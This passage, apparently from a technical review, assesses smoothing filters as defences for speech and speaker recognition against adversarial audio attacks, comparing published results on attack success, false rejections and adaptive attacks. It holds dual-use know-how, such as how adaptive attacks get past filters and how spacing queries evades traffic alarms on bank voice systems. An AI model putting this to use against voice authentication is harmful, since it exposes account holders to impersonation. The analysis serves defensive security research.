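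Xu and colleagues replied to this attack in the final version of *Feature Squeezing*. With a more accurate MNIST classifier and a much stricter alarm threshold, untargeted attacks succeeded 68% of the time rather than always. Limiting the change to any pixel to 0.3 as well reduced the rate to 1%. With no limit on the size of the change, varying the rounding cutoff at random reduced the rate from 68% to 17%, though an attacker who prepared for three different cutoffs raised it to 46.5%. These results come from a detector that relies heavily on rounding, tested on images that are already nearly black and white. They do not restore the case for using a median filter alone, and speech has no equivalent of an image that stays recognisable when reduced to two values.

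### The first tests on speech

Yang and colleagues asked whether these lessons from images also apply to sound. They tested four defences against three attacks made without knowledge of the defence. The defences were a median filter (k = 7), quantisation, down-sampling to 8 kHz and an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a recording and rebuilds it.

The first attack targeted a classifier that recognises ten short commands such as "yes" and "stop". A genetic algorithm, which builds new perturbations from the most successful earlier ones, made the classifier output the attacker's chosen word 84% of the time. The median filter reduced this to 2.7%, and quantisation and down-sampling did about as well. The second attack, CommanderSong, hides voice commands in music. The speech recogniser picked up the hidden command in all 25 songs without a defence and in one after median smoothing.

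For the third attack, Yang and colleagues targeted DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech, using a version of Carlini-Wagner that makes the network output a sentence of the attacker's choice. They attacked 50 recordings from each of two collections, LibriSpeech (audiobooks) and Common Voice (volunteers' recordings), and measured how well each defence recovered the original words. The word error rate in the table counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, so added words can push it above 100%.

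| Defence | LibriSpeech, unaltered | LibriSpeech, attacked | Common Voice, unaltered | Common Voice, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 102.8% | 27.5% | 95.9% |
| Median, k = 7 | 3.6% | 35.1% | 27.0% | 73.6% |
| Quantisation, q = 256 | 3.5% | 29.1% | 42.9% | 70.7% |
| Down-sampling to 8 kHz | 11.8% | 41.2% | 31.2% | 69.6% |
| Autoencoder | 30.0% | 99.4% | 57.6% | 76.5% |

Median smoothing was the only defence that did almost no harm to unaltered speech in both collections. It also recovered about two-thirds of the words in the attacked audiobooks, but transcripts of the attacked Common Voice recordings remained mostly wrong. A filter can block the attacker's sentence and still leave a transcript of little use.

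The filter gave little protection once the attacker knew about it. Yang and colleagues repeated the DeepSpeech attack with the median filter built into it, and the attack succeeded on 98% of the LibriSpeech recordings and 96% of the Common Voice ones. Quantisation and down-sampling also failed in at least 90% of cases.

In speech recognition, unlike on images, the attacker needed a larger perturbation to get past smoothing. Its peak rose by about 12 decibels with the median, or roughly four times, and by 10 decibels with the mean, or roughly three times. Getting past quantisation raised the peak by 25 decibels or more. Even so, the perturbations that got past smoothing stayed more than 23 decibels below the peak of the speech, well within the range that Yang and colleagues considered tolerable to listeners.

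### Checking whether the words hold together

Yang and colleagues preferred a different defence, which they called temporal dependency. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately, such as the first half, and compares the result with the corresponding part of the full transcript. With ordinary speech the two nearly agree. In one of their examples, the attacked recording came out as "this is an adversarial example", but its first half alone came out as "thes on adequate". The attacker had tuned the perturbation to work on the whole sentence, so it no longer produced the intended words when the recording was cut.

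They scored the check by the area under the curve, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attacked recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would score 50%. When it compared the transcripts by word error rate, the check scored 93.0% on LibriSpeech and 93.6% on Common Voice.

They also tried to defeat the check. Attacking only the first part of the recording almost never worked, and neither did attacking the two parts separately and joining them. But when they optimised the perturbation for the whole recording and its first half together, and the defender also cut at the halfway point, the area under the curve fell to 60.7%. Cutting at a random point raised it to 88.9%. The check therefore depends on the attacker not knowing where the cut will fall, and a fixed smoothing filter lacks this kind of secrecy.

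### Attacks that survive smoothing without preparing for it

Two later studies tested smoothing against stronger attacks on commercial speech recognition. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) introduced two such attacks. Occam sends many queries to a transcription service and uses only the transcripts it gets back. NI-Occam, which sends no queries, uses a separate model to find which parts of a spoken command matter most for recognition, blends them into other audio and plays the result to a voice assistant through a loudspeaker.

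Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented ZQ-Attack in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. The attack starts from a quiet synthetic recording of the target command and refines it on several speech recognisers of different designs, without querying the one it is meant to fool.

None of these attacks was designed to account for the filter. The table lists them alongside the two earlier attacks for which Yang and colleagues reported success rates.

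| Attack | Tested by | No filter | k = 3 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, single words | Yang and colleagues | 84% | – | 2.7% |
| CommanderSong | Yang and colleagues | 100% | – | 4% |
| Occam | Zheng and colleagues | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| NI-Occam | Zheng and colleagues | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| ZQ-Attack, four services | Fang and colleagues | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

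ZQ-Attack also succeeded every time at k = 5. It failed only once in the smoothing tests, on Alibaba's service, and succeeded with every recording at every setting on Microsoft's, Tencent's and OpenAI's. The samples are small, and the drop for NI-Occam amounts to two recordings, but the gap between Occam and ZQ-Attack is too wide to put down to chance. Both papers also name a median filter but describe an average, so it is unclear which they used.

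Zheng and colleagues attribute NI-Occam's resilience to the pieces of real command speech it contains. The same explanation fits ZQ-Attack, which begins with a complete spoken command. A filter mild enough to leave ordinary speech intelligible will also leave a faint second voice intelligible, because both occupy the same frequencies. Loudness does not seem to be the reason, since ZQ-Attack was quieter but survived better. Its recordings for online services had an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 22 decibels, compared with under 10 for NI-Occam.

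Transfer between models may also matter. An attacker who can't query the target needs a perturbation that works on unfamiliar recognisers, and putting a short filter in front of a recogniser changes it far less than replacing it with another design would. An attack built to transfer may therefore partly resist smoothing without being designed to, which undermines the idea that a filter is safe as long as attackers don't know about it.

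### Why speaker recognition is a different problem

To trick a transcription system into carrying out a command, an attacker must get a whole series of words right. If a filter leaves each word of a five-word command intact with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the full command survives only about a third of the time. A speaker recognition system bases its decision on one score for the whole recording, so damage to a few frames may not stop the attack if the rest still point to the wrong person.

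By the margin calculation in the previous section, an attack that keeps 80% of its effect on the score after smoothing still succeeds if κ is at least a quarter of D, the original recording's distance below the threshold. At κ = 0 the attack has no margin, and smoothing may work as well as it did against Occam.

Like speaker recognition, the single-word test ends in one label, so it may be a closer comparison than transcription. Yang and colleagues thought that classification might be easier to defend than transcription because it relies on local features of the sound rather than on how the sound unfolds over time. The fall from 84% to 2.7% is encouraging for smoothing, but the attack was weak. Their genetic algorithm could change each sample by no more than 5 steps of a 16-bit file, compared with about 65 at the usual bound in speaker attacks. It also worked on one-second recordings, which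 gave it fewer samples across which to combine small changes.

The nearly unchanged error rates for unaltered speech in Yang and colleagues' tests also don't show that smoothing is harmless to speaker recognition. As Chen and colleagues note in the FakeBob paper, speech contains both words and the traits of the person saying them, and speech recognition uses the words while speaker recognition uses the traits. A speech recogniser learns to ignore differences between voices, so a filter that slightly changes the character of a voice should hardly affect its accuracy. The same change could make a speaker recognition system fail to recognise a genuine customer.

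Speech recognition systems can also use a language model, which favours likely sequences of words, to correct some errors. With a language model, DeepSpeech's word error rate on attacked LibriSpeech recordings after median smoothing was 35.1%, compared with 57.9% without one. Smoothing also did more harm to unaltered recordings when there was no language model, raising their error rate from 12.4% to 16.4%. Speaker recognition systems don't have this help, because grammar doesn't show who is talking.

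The temporal-dependency check failed to transfer from speech recognition to speaker recognition. Chen and colleagues tested it against FakeBob, along with the median filter and two other defences from speech recognition, because they knew of none designed for attacks on speaker recognition. Its areas under the curve were 46.7% and 50.5%, about the same as guessing. FakeBob changes who seems to be speaking but leaves the words alone, so the transcript of the first part agrees with the full transcript just as it does for an ordinary recording.

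A result from Zheng and colleagues suggests that the check would catch few attacks if a defender adapted it to compare speaker scores instead of transcripts. They used Occam against Microsoft's speaker identification service and split the attacked recordings in two at random points. The attack still succeeded 80% of the time, whereas the same check had detected all of Occam's attacks on speech recognition.

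## Smoothing against speaker attacks made without knowledge of the filter

A smoothing filter is most likely to work against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Chen and colleagues tested this case twice, first with FakeBob alone and then with 22 variants of seven attacks. In both tests the median filter stopped many of the attacks but made the system much worse at recognising genuine speakers. The mean filter, which only the second test included, reduced accuracy on ordinary speech only slightly but failed completely against the strongest attacks.

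### FakeBob and the median filter

In the FakeBob paper, Chen and colleagues made adversarial versions of 100 recordings by attacking an undefended GMM system doing open-set identification, with ε = 0.002. They then median-filtered the adversarial recordings before passing them to the same system, using every odd kernel size k from 1 to 19, where k = 1 leaves the recording unchanged. An attack counted as successful if the system accepted the recording as any enrolled speaker, even one the attacker hadn't targeted.

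The median filter cut the success rate of attacks with κ = 0, which leaves no margin, from 99% to almost 0%. It was ineffective against stronger attacks with κ between 0 and 5.

Even the success against the weaker attacks was expensive, because the false rejection rate rose from 4.2% to at least 35%.

A κ of 5 is very large on this system's scale, where raising the threshold by 0.012 roughly halves the false acceptance rate. Even an attack with κ = 1 aims to clear the threshold by about 80 times that amount. The filter would probably have to remove nearly all of the attack's effect, but the exact fraction can't be calculated because Chen and colleagues don't report how far below the threshold the original recordings scored.

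Attackers also have reasons unrelated to filters to raise κ. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues crafted recordings on one i-vector system and tested them on another with frames twice as long. The success rate rose with κ and reached 100% at κ = 4.5. When they played recordings through a loudspeaker to open-set systems, they used κ = 3 for the GMM and κ = 5 for the i-vector system. Both experiments allowed a much louder perturbation (ε = 0.05), but attackers who expect the audio to pass through an unfamiliar system or a real room will still want a margin. The same margin helps against a filter they don't know about, so the κ = 0 result describes a rather careless attacker.

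The paper also gives one figure for the median filter on an i-vector system, where k = 3 raised false rejections by only 7% (presumably percentage points) from a baseline of 1.0%. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the i-vector is the more robust of the two models, but they didn't say how many attacks the filter stopped at that setting.

### Seven attacks on an i-vector system

The 2022 study is more informative because it covers attacks of very different strengths. Chen and colleagues enrolled ten speakers, five men and five women, in an i-vector system doing closed-set identification. They attacked 100 further recordings of each speaker, averaging about four seconds, and counted any wrong answer as a successful attack. They saved every attacked recording as a 16-bit file before testing it, because rounding to 16 bits can itself undo a very faint perturbation.

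The table gives the share of recordings that the system still attributed to the right speaker.

| Attack | No filter | Mean, k = 17 | Median, k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 98.1% | 83.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 6.5% | 96.8% | 77.1% |
| SirenAttack | 18.7% | 69.3% | 70.6% |
| FakeBob | 19.8% | 47.5% | 71.5% |
| FGSM | 42.3% | 46.0% | 65.6% |
| Kenansville | 8.0% | 21.9% | 41.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 0% | 0% | 26.9% |
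| PGD, 10 to 100 steps | 0% | 0% | 17.1% to 24.5% |
| CW∞, 10 to 100 steps | 0% | 0% | 17.1% to 24.4% |

With no filter (the undefended column), FakeBob failed on about a fifth of the recordings within its limit of 200 rounds. Assuming the system still got those recordings right after smoothing, the mean filter undid about a third of the successful attacks and the median filter about two-thirds. On the same assumption, the mean filter did almost nothing against FGSM.

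A filter is unlikely to give higher accuracy on attacked speech than on ordinary speech, and this limit also differs between the two filters. With the median filter, accuracy on ordinary recordings is only 83.9%. Against Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0, accuracy with each filter is close to its level on ordinary speech, so the mean filter leads by nearly 20 points because it reduces accuracy on ordinary speech less.

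Chen and colleagues chose the kernel size with the best R1 score against FGSM. R1, explained below, combines accuracy on ordinary and attacked speech. They used FGSM because it was the weakest attack, and reasoned that a good setting should at least defend well against it. The mean filter improved R1 only slightly on this test. Its score against FGSM alone works out at 62.6% with k = 17, compared with 59.4% for no filter, while the median filter with k = 7 scores 73.6%. They tuned neither kernel size against PGD, and they acknowledge that other settings may suit other attacks better.

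### Margin and loudness

The effect of confidence is clearest in the Carlini-Wagner attack, because Chen and colleagues ran it at six values of κ and changed nothing else about its goal. In the table, "lead" means the wrong speaker's average margin before any filtering.

| κ | Signal-to-noise ratio | Lead | Accuracy, mean | Accuracy, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0 dB | 1.1 | 96.8% | 77.1% |
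| 2 | 51.4 dB | 2.9 | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 49.7 dB | 6.4 | 87.4% | 73.2% |
| 10 | 47.1 dB | 11.3 | 65.5% | 68.8% |
| 20 | 42.1 dB | 21.3 | 20.1% | 57.9% |
| 50 | 30.4 dB | 51.4 | 0% | 26.9% |

As κ increases, the mean filter goes from nearly perfect to useless. The median filter starts lower but declines more slowly, and it overtakes the mean filter between κ = 5 and κ = 10.

The perturbation also gets louder down the table, so the effects of loudness and margin can't be separated from these rows alone. Comparing FakeBob with the 100-step PGD attack helps separate them, because the two are equally loud but PGD has a far larger margin. With the mean filter, the system's accuracy was 47.5% against FakeBob and 0% against PGD. With the median filter, it was 71.5% against FakeBob and 24.5% against PGD.

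A quieter attack can be harder to stop. At κ = 20, the Carlini-Wagner perturbation has less than a third of FakeBob's amplitude, yet after mean filtering the system recognised only 20.1% of the recordings. Chen and colleagues concluded that how much an attack distorts the audio does not directly correlate with how well a defence works against it.

This also explains why the median filter in the FakeBob paper stopped low-confidence attacks but not high-confidence ones, even though both were held to the same bound of 0.002.

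Margin only partly explains how easily a filter undoes an attack. The mean filter restored nearly all of the Carlini-Wagner recordings at κ = 0 but only about a third of the successful FakeBob ones, even though FakeBob's average lead is smaller. The reason may be that FakeBob's perturbation has about twelve times the amplitude. Once a filter breaks the fine tuning of a very quiet perturbation, what remains is almost clean speech, and the right speaker's score recovers. The remains of a louder perturbation can keep distorting the features. Kenansville is an extreme case, because no filter can restore the parts of the speech that the attack discards.

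An attack's lead on the undefended system is also only a rough guide to how well it survives filtering. Going from 10 to 100 steps raised PGD's lead from 46 to 67, but accuracy with the median filter was 21.3% at 10 steps, 17.1% at 20 and 24.5% at 100. When Chen and colleagues measured the attacks' strength again after median filtering, it still rose steadily with κ for Carlini-Wagner but fluctuated with the number of steps for PGD. They suggest this is because Carlini-Wagner gets louder as κ rises, while PGD hardly gets louder with more steps.

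The mean filter's 0% accuracy against PGD depends on the attacker's step size. In the main test, PGD moved each sample by a fifth of ε at every step. When Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with 100 steps of a hundredth of ε each, accuracy rose to 24.8% with the mean filter and 58.0% with the median. The attack itself still worked, since accuracy stayed at 0.0% after a high-quality MP3 conversion, which barely changes the audio. With steps five times smaller again, accuracy fell to 0.0% with the mean filter and 50.4% with the median. These results follow no obvious pattern, and the paper suggests no explanation. PGD therefore defeats the mean filter only at some settings, although an attacker can easily choose them.

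### Why the median does better against PGD

High confidence alone can't explain why the mean filter failed against PGD, because the model classified about a fifth of the same recordings correctly after median filtering.

The most likely explanation is that the i-vector system's feature normalisation cancels most of the effect of a linear filter, but not that of a median filter. This is an inference, but the rest of the 2022 study's results fit it. The low-pass filter, the band-pass filter and down-sampling are also essentially linear, and none of them exceeded 0.3% against PGD or CW∞ in the main test.

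A second research group found the same split on a different model, a speaker verification system built on a 34-layer ResNet. In *Voting for the right answer*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used smoothing filters as a baseline for their own defence. They attacked 10,000 VoxCeleb1 trials with five steps of the basic iterative method, raising the scores of impostors and lowering those of genuine speakers. Their strongest attack used ε = 10 (apparently in 16-bit sample units), much less than the usual 65.

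| | No filter | Gaussian | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors accepted, no attack | 2.24% | 1.88% | 2.69% | 0.98% |
| Impostors accepted, ε = 10 | 89.38% | 80.70% | 82.89% | 12.35% |
| Genuine speakers rejected, no attack | 2.56% | 3.04% | 2.05% | 19.55% |
| Genuine speakers rejected, ε = 10 | 91.94% | 87.58% | 87.13% | 55.42% |

The two linear filters give nearly the same results as each other and as no filter, while the median filter blocks most of the attacking impostors. The paper doesn't give the kernel sizes, so a longer mean filter might have done better. In the 2022 study, however, the mean filter had a longer window than the median filter and still performed worse.

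Part of the median's success may come from lowering scores in general, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. In the first and third rows, the system with the filter accepted fewer ordinary impostors but also rejected many more genuine speakers. The filter must also have undone part of the attack, because lower scores can't explain the last row. There the attack tried to make the system reject genuine speakers, so lower scores would have helped the attacker, yet the median reduced rejections from 91.94% to 55.42%.

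### The cost to genuine speakers

The four tests on ordinary speech used different models and tasks, but the same filter reduced accuracy most in each. The table gives the error rate for enrolled speakers, which counts false rejections or, in closed-set identification, recordings attributed to the wrong person.

| System | Filter | Errors without filter | Errors with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMM, open-set | Median, k = 3 to 19 | 4.2% | at least 35% |
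| i-vector, open-set | Median, k = 3 | 1.0% | about 8% |
| i-vector, closed-set | Median, k = 7 | 0.2% | 16.1% |
| i-vector, closed-set | Mean, k = 17 | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| ResNet, verification | Median | 2.56% | 19.55% |
| ResNet, verification | Mean | 2.56% | 2.05% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the increase to the median filter's heavy distortion of the speech signal. A false rejection rate of 19.55% would be hard to accept in practice. At the Bank of Ireland, which handles 11,000 calls a day, the extra 17 percentage points would mean turning away almost 1,900 more genuine callers daily, if the same rates applied. The i-vector system's 16.1% may understate the problem, because that system only had to choose among ten people. With more enrolled speakers, more voices would be close to the correct speaker's.

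The GMM's 35% is probably due as much to the model as to the filter. When Chen and colleagues played ordinary recordings through a loudspeaker one metre from a phone, the open-set GMM system rejected 65% of enrolled speakers' recordings, while the i-vector system rejected none. A system that handles replayed speech this badly is unlikely to handle median-filtered speech well. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial defense for automatic speaker verification by cascaded self-supervised learning models*, report that median, mean and Gaussian filters all raised the equal error rate on ordinary speech from 8.87% to between 27% and 30%, but they appear to have smoothed the acoustic features rather than the waveform.

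Some of the loss of accuracy on genuine speech may be avoidable. Chen and colleagues used an i-vector model trained on unfiltered speech and didn't retrain it, because they considered its accuracy still sufficient. Wu and colleagues also set their threshold on unfiltered speech. A model trained on smoothed recordings might distinguish them better, and a lower threshold would accept more genuine speakers, though it would also readmit some of the attacks. Only an experiment that resets the threshold after filtering can show how much the median filter reduces accuracy, and none of these papers includes one.

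### What the R1 score hides

Chen and colleagues ranked their defences by the R1 score, which is the harmonic mean of benign accuracy A_b and adversarial accuracy A_a:

R1 = 2 · A_b · A_a / (A_b + A_a).

A harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a defence scores well only if it protects both groups. For A_a, Chen and colleagues used the plain average over all 22 attacks: FGSM, six versions each of PGD, CW∞ and Carlini-Wagner, and the three black-box attacks.

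For the mean filter, the 22 accuracies average 25.0%, which gives

R1 = 2 · 98.1 · 25.0 / (98.1 + 25.0) = 39.8%.

The median's accuracies average 39.7%, so

R1 = 2 · 83.9 · 39.7 / (83.9 + 39.7) = 53.9%.

The mean filter averages 25.0% across the 22 attacks, compared with 8.3% with no defence, but its score varies widely by attack. It scored exactly 0% against 13 of them and averaged 61% against the other nine. Only Kenansville and Carlini-Wagner at κ = 20 produced scores close to the overall average.

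The average also depends on how many versions of each attack the researchers ran. If each of the seven attacks counted once, the mean filter's R1 score would rise from 39.8% to 51.7%, and the median filter's from 53.9% to 63.0%. Adding more versions of PGD would lower both scores.

An attacker doesn't pick attacks from the list at random, so the worst case is a better guide to security than the average. When R1 is calculated from the lowest adversarial accuracy, the mean filter scores 0% and the median filter scores 28.4%. Chen and colleagues describe all 22 of their defences as having good usability, because each one improved on the undefended score. That standard is generous, because the undefended score is 8.3% and a defence can beat it by stopping only the weakest attacks.

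R1 also weights the two accuracies equally, although a bank gets far more genuine callers than attackers. The median filter's 16-point loss in benign accuracy would therefore affect far more calls than its gains against attacks.

### Cloned and disguised voices

Chen and colleagues also ran a small test of both filters against cloned voices, on the same i-vector system. They gave a speech synthesis tool ten recordings of each enrolled speaker and had it produce ten sentences in each voice. They also tried two versions of the hidden voice attack, which distorts a recording of the victim until people hear only noise but the system still recognises the speaker. One version reverses the waveform within very short windows, and the other speeds up the recording.

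| Attack success rate | No filter | Mean, k = 17 | Median, k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised speech | 96.0% | 91.0% | 66.3% |
| Hidden voice, reversed windows | 96.1% | 70.0% | 52.8% |
| Hidden voice, speeded up | 96.0% | 73.7% | 49.3% |

The mean filter has almost no effect on cloned speech, as expected, because there is no perturbation to remove and a filter that leaves a genuine voice recognisable will do the same for a good copy. The median filter stops about a third of the clones, but it also makes the system misidentify 16% of the real speakers. Part of its effect on clones therefore comes from the same damage to the voice, and the clones were less convincing to begin with.

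The hidden voice attacks fare worse, probably because their recordings are close to the decision boundary, much like FakeBob's. They end up there because the attacker in this test started with the most severe distortion and reduced it only until the system recognised the speaker.

### Tests on newer systems

Few studies have tested smoothing on the models that people would install today. One exception is *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, which tested a median filter with k = 3 on ECAPA-TDNN in 2025, using the code that Chen and colleagues had released with their 2022 study. Unlike FakeBob, the attacks it tested aimed to stop the system from recognising a recording's real speaker, as someone might do to protect their privacy.

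The stronger of the two attacks was a version of the basic iterative method with momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction. It raised the equal error rate from 1.2% to 56.7% for male speakers and from 1.6% to 53.7% for female speakers. Median filtering reduced these rates to 38.7% and 37.3%, which are still too high for a verification system to be of practical use. The same recordings also worked to some extent on a second model that they weren't designed to attack, with equal error rates of 18.0% and 18.9%. The filter reduced both to about 13%.

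The other attack uses a neural network, trained in advance, that generates a perturbation in one pass. It was weaker, with equal error rates of 18.6% and 19.3%, which the filter barely reduced, to 18.1% and 18.9%. The filtered figures may be a copying error, because the paper lists the same two for a denoising network tested alongside the filter. On the second model, the median filter worked well against this attack, cutting the equal error rate for male speakers from 12.2% to 4.9%.

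The study also measured each recording's signal-to-noise ratio relative to the original speech. The ratio was 31.2 decibels after the momentum attack and 15.4 decibels after filtering, so the filter changed the waveform far more than the attack had. The filter used the shortest possible median window, about a fifth of a millisecond. The words remained recognisable, as they did in Yang and colleagues' tests. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had a word error rate of 4.8% on the attacked recordings and 5.2% after filtering. The study gives no equal error rate for filtered genuine speech, so the filter's effect on how well ECAPA-TDNN recognises genuine speakers remains unknown.

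More recent work on defences tends to use other baselines. In 2026, Bai and colleagues tested their method on ECAPA-TDNN and compared it with diffusion-based purifiers, which clean a recording by regenerating it. The survey by Kamel and colleagues doesn't fill the gap, because it leaves a systematic treatment of defences to others.

Waveform smoothing appears not to have been tested in published work on speaker recognition systems built on WavLM or similar self-supervised models, though the literature is large and such a test may exist. The older results are a poor guide to how well smoothing would work on these models, because the models have no cepstral features to normalise. A mean filter could stop more attacks than it did on older systems, or it could reduce accuracy more for genuine speakers.

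## Smoothing against speaker attacks that take the filter into account

Smoothing loses most of its effect when the attacker crafts the recording with the filter in place. On images and in speech recognition, such attacks defeated the median filter almost every time. In speaker recognition, the FakeBob attack got past a median filter with about three times as many queries as it needed without one.

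### The adaptive problem

Let g be the smoothing filter. In verification, the adaptive attacker looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

max(θ − S(g(x + δ)), −κ), with |δ(i)| ≤ ε for every sample i.

This problem differs from the non-adaptive one only in that the score comes from the filtered recording. The bound ε still applies to the recording before filtering, because that is the version a person might hear. Chen and colleagues (2022) built their adaptive attacks the same way for closed-set identification.

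A non-adaptive attacker needs a margin κ large enough for the attack to survive filtering. An adaptive attacker measures the score after filtering, so κ = 0 is enough. Because the filter is deterministic, a recording that barely succeeds in the attacker's own test will succeed again on the real system.

The filter still restricts the attacker. With the mean filter, the restriction depends on frequency. For k = 17, a perturbation at 250 Hz keeps 89% of its amplitude, but at 1,000 Hz the attacker would need 17 times the amplitude to get the same signal through. An adaptive attacker can therefore concentrate the perturbation at low frequencies. This may be unnecessary if the system normalises its features, because the filter weakens the speech by the same factor as the perturbation.

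How much a median filter limits the attacker depends on the shape of the waveform. Where the speech rises or falls steeply, the filter returns each sample unchanged, so the attacker has full control. On flatter stretches, neighbouring windows share most of their samples, so the attacker can't freely push one output sample up and the next one down. The attacker can still raise or lower the whole stretch together, because the filter passes such a shift in full.

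### Gradients through the filter

A white-box attacker needs to know how the loss responds to each sample of the unfiltered recording. Let G(i) be the gradient of the loss at sample i of the filtered recording. For the mean filter, the gradient at sample j of the unfiltered recording is

[G(j − m) + … + G(j + m)] / k,

which is the same mean filter applied to the gradient. For the median, it is the sum of G(i) over all the windows in which sample j supplies the middle value. A sample that supplies no middle value has a gradient of zero and stays where it is for that step, but it may become a middle value later as its neighbours move.

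The alternating perturbation from the earlier worked example shows what an attacker gains by accounting for the filter. Suppose the model is most sensitive to that pattern, so that G alternates between +1 and −1. A non-adaptive attacker adds +0.002, −0.002 and so on. A mean filter with k = 3 turns this into −0.0007, +0.0007, which moves the score away from the attacker's goal. An adaptive attacker computes a gradient of (−1 + 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3 at a sample where G is +1, and so subtracts 0.002 there. The filter inverts the change, and the model receives +0.0007. This moves the score towards the attacker's goal, though only a third as strongly as the perturbation would without the filter. The smaller gradient doesn't slow the attack, because FGSM and PGD use only its sign.

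Some other defences make gradients harder to use. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and a randomised defence gives a different gradient each time. Chen and colleagues needed workarounds to attack both, but the standard attacks worked on smoothing without changes.

### Attackers who adapt without knowing it

A black-box attacker doesn't need these formulas. At each step, FakeBob estimates the gradient from the scores of 50 queries. If the live system smooths everything it receives, those scores already include the filter's effect, so FakeBob estimates the gradient of the filtered system. The attacker doesn't need to know the kernel size, or even that there is a filter. FakeBob's estimate of the threshold accounts for the filter in the same way.

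In the 2022 study, the adaptive versions of FakeBob, SirenAttack and Kenansville differ from the original, non-adaptive versions only in sending their queries through the filter. The non-adaptive versions assume an unusual attacker, who can query a copy of the system without the filter, perhaps an older version, but doesn't query the real system while crafting the recording. FakeBob's low success rates against smoothing in the previous section apply to this attacker.

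### FakeBob against a median filter

In the FakeBob paper, Chen and colleagues ran the attack directly against a GMM system with a median filter (k = 7), again on the open-set task with ε = 0.002. They counted an attack as successful only if the system accepted the recording as the speaker the attacker had chosen. Their non-adaptive test had counted acceptance as any enrolled speaker.

| Success rate | Iterations allowed, no filter | Iterations allowed, median | Queries, no filter | Queries, median |
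|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 250 | 4,500 | 12,500 |
| 99% | up to 1,000 | 15,000 | up to 50,000 | 750,000 |

Most attacks finish before reaching these limits. Without a filter, attacks averaged 38 iterations, or 1,900 queries, and took just under four minutes on the researchers' server. At that speed, 250 iterations would take about 25 minutes and 15,000 iterations about a day.

When the attack takes the filter into account, it regains nearly all the success that κ = 0 recordings lost in the non-adaptive test. Chen and colleagues concluded that the filter makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them, and they got similar results on an i-vector system.

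They don't explain why the attack takes extra effort, but part of the reason is probably that the filter lowers scores in general, so the attack starts further below the threshold. The starting score strongly affects how long an attack takes. On an undefended i-vector system with a threshold of 1.45, recordings that started at a score of −0.5 or less took 187 iterations on average, while those that started between 1 and 1.5 took four.

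If so, a defender could get some of the same effect by raising the threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised it from 0.091 to 0.103 on the undefended GMM system, the average attack went from 38 to 54 iterations, and the false rejection rate went from 4.2% to about 5.8%. The median filter lengthened attacks more, but it also raised the false rejection rate to at least 35%.

Damaging the audio doesn't always increase the computation an attack needs. When Chen and colleagues halved the sampling rate instead of smoothing, FakeBob succeeded every time within 200 iterations. Without any defence, its success rate had stayed at 99% even with 16,000 iterations. They suspect that down-sampling made the system worse at recognising speakers.

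### Adaptive attacks on the i-vector system

In their 2022 study, Chen and colleagues repeated their tests on the i-vector system with adaptive attacks. They reran FGSM, PGD, CW∞, Carlini-Wagner and the three black-box attacks against the median filter, and each did better than its non-adaptive version, including the weaker attacks, which had accounted for most of the filter's good results. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer doesn't need to alter the 16.1% of ordinary recordings that the system already gets wrong after median filtering.

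FGSM, Carlini-Wagner, FakeBob and Kenansville all became more effective when adapted to the mean filter. Adaptive versions of PGD and CW∞ were not tested, because the non-adaptive versions had already reduced accuracy to 0%.

SirenAttack was the exception. At ε = 0.002, its adaptive version was no stronger against the mean filter than the original, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the bound being too tight. At ε = 0.02, the system with the mean filter still recognised 42.9% of the non-adaptive recordings but none of the adaptive ones. If the attack used this larger bound as fully as the smaller one, the perturbation would have ten times the amplitude, which is an increase of 20 decibels. The signal-to-noise ratio would then fall from 31 decibels to around 11, and people would probably hear the perturbation.

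The mean filter therefore holds up against a quiet SirenAttack, but this may be mostly because the attack is weak. In the FakeBob paper, another attack based on particle swarms succeeded in only 33% of attempts on an undefended i-vector system, compared with 99% for FakeBob. FakeBob and SirenAttack both work from the system's scores, so an attacker who can run one can usually run the other.

Chen and colleagues also made adaptive versions of the cloned and hidden voices from the previous section. The table gives attack success rates, which were about 96% for all three without a filter.

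| Attack | Mean, non-adaptive | Mean, adaptive | Median, non-adaptive | Median, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised speech | 91.0% | 92.5% | 66.3% | 84.5% |
| Hidden voice, reversed windows | 70.0% | 93.8% | 52.8% | 81.2% |
| Hidden voice, speeded up | 73.7% | 89.5% | 49.3% | 84.0% |

With the median filter, the system recognises 83.9% of genuine recordings, and every adaptive attack succeeds at a rate within three percentage points of that. The filter therefore barely separates these attacks from real speakers.

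For the cloned voices, the attacker added a perturbation with ε = 0.002 that moved the filtered clone closer to the victim's real recordings. The hidden voice attacks took even less work. The attacker keeps reducing the distortion until the filtered system recognises the speaker, with only 19 settings to try for the reversed windows and 38 for the speed. But reducing the distortion also makes the recording easier for a bystander to understand.

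### Whether a higher cost is worth having

A defence that can be beaten can still be useful if it makes attacks too much work to be worthwhile. With the median filter, FakeBob needed a limit of 12,500 queries to reach 90% success, up from 4,500. That increase matters only if something stops the attacker between those two numbers. The filter doesn't change the outcome at a bank that locks an account after five failed attempts, because the lockout already blocks the attack, or at a service that never locks anyone out, because the attacker can make all 12,500 queries.

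Chen and colleagues point out that attackers can space out their queries to avoid burdening the server. At one query every ten seconds, 4,500 queries take half a day and 12,500 take about a day and a half. Spacing them out might avoid setting off a traffic alarm, but it wouldn't get around a limit on failed attempts.

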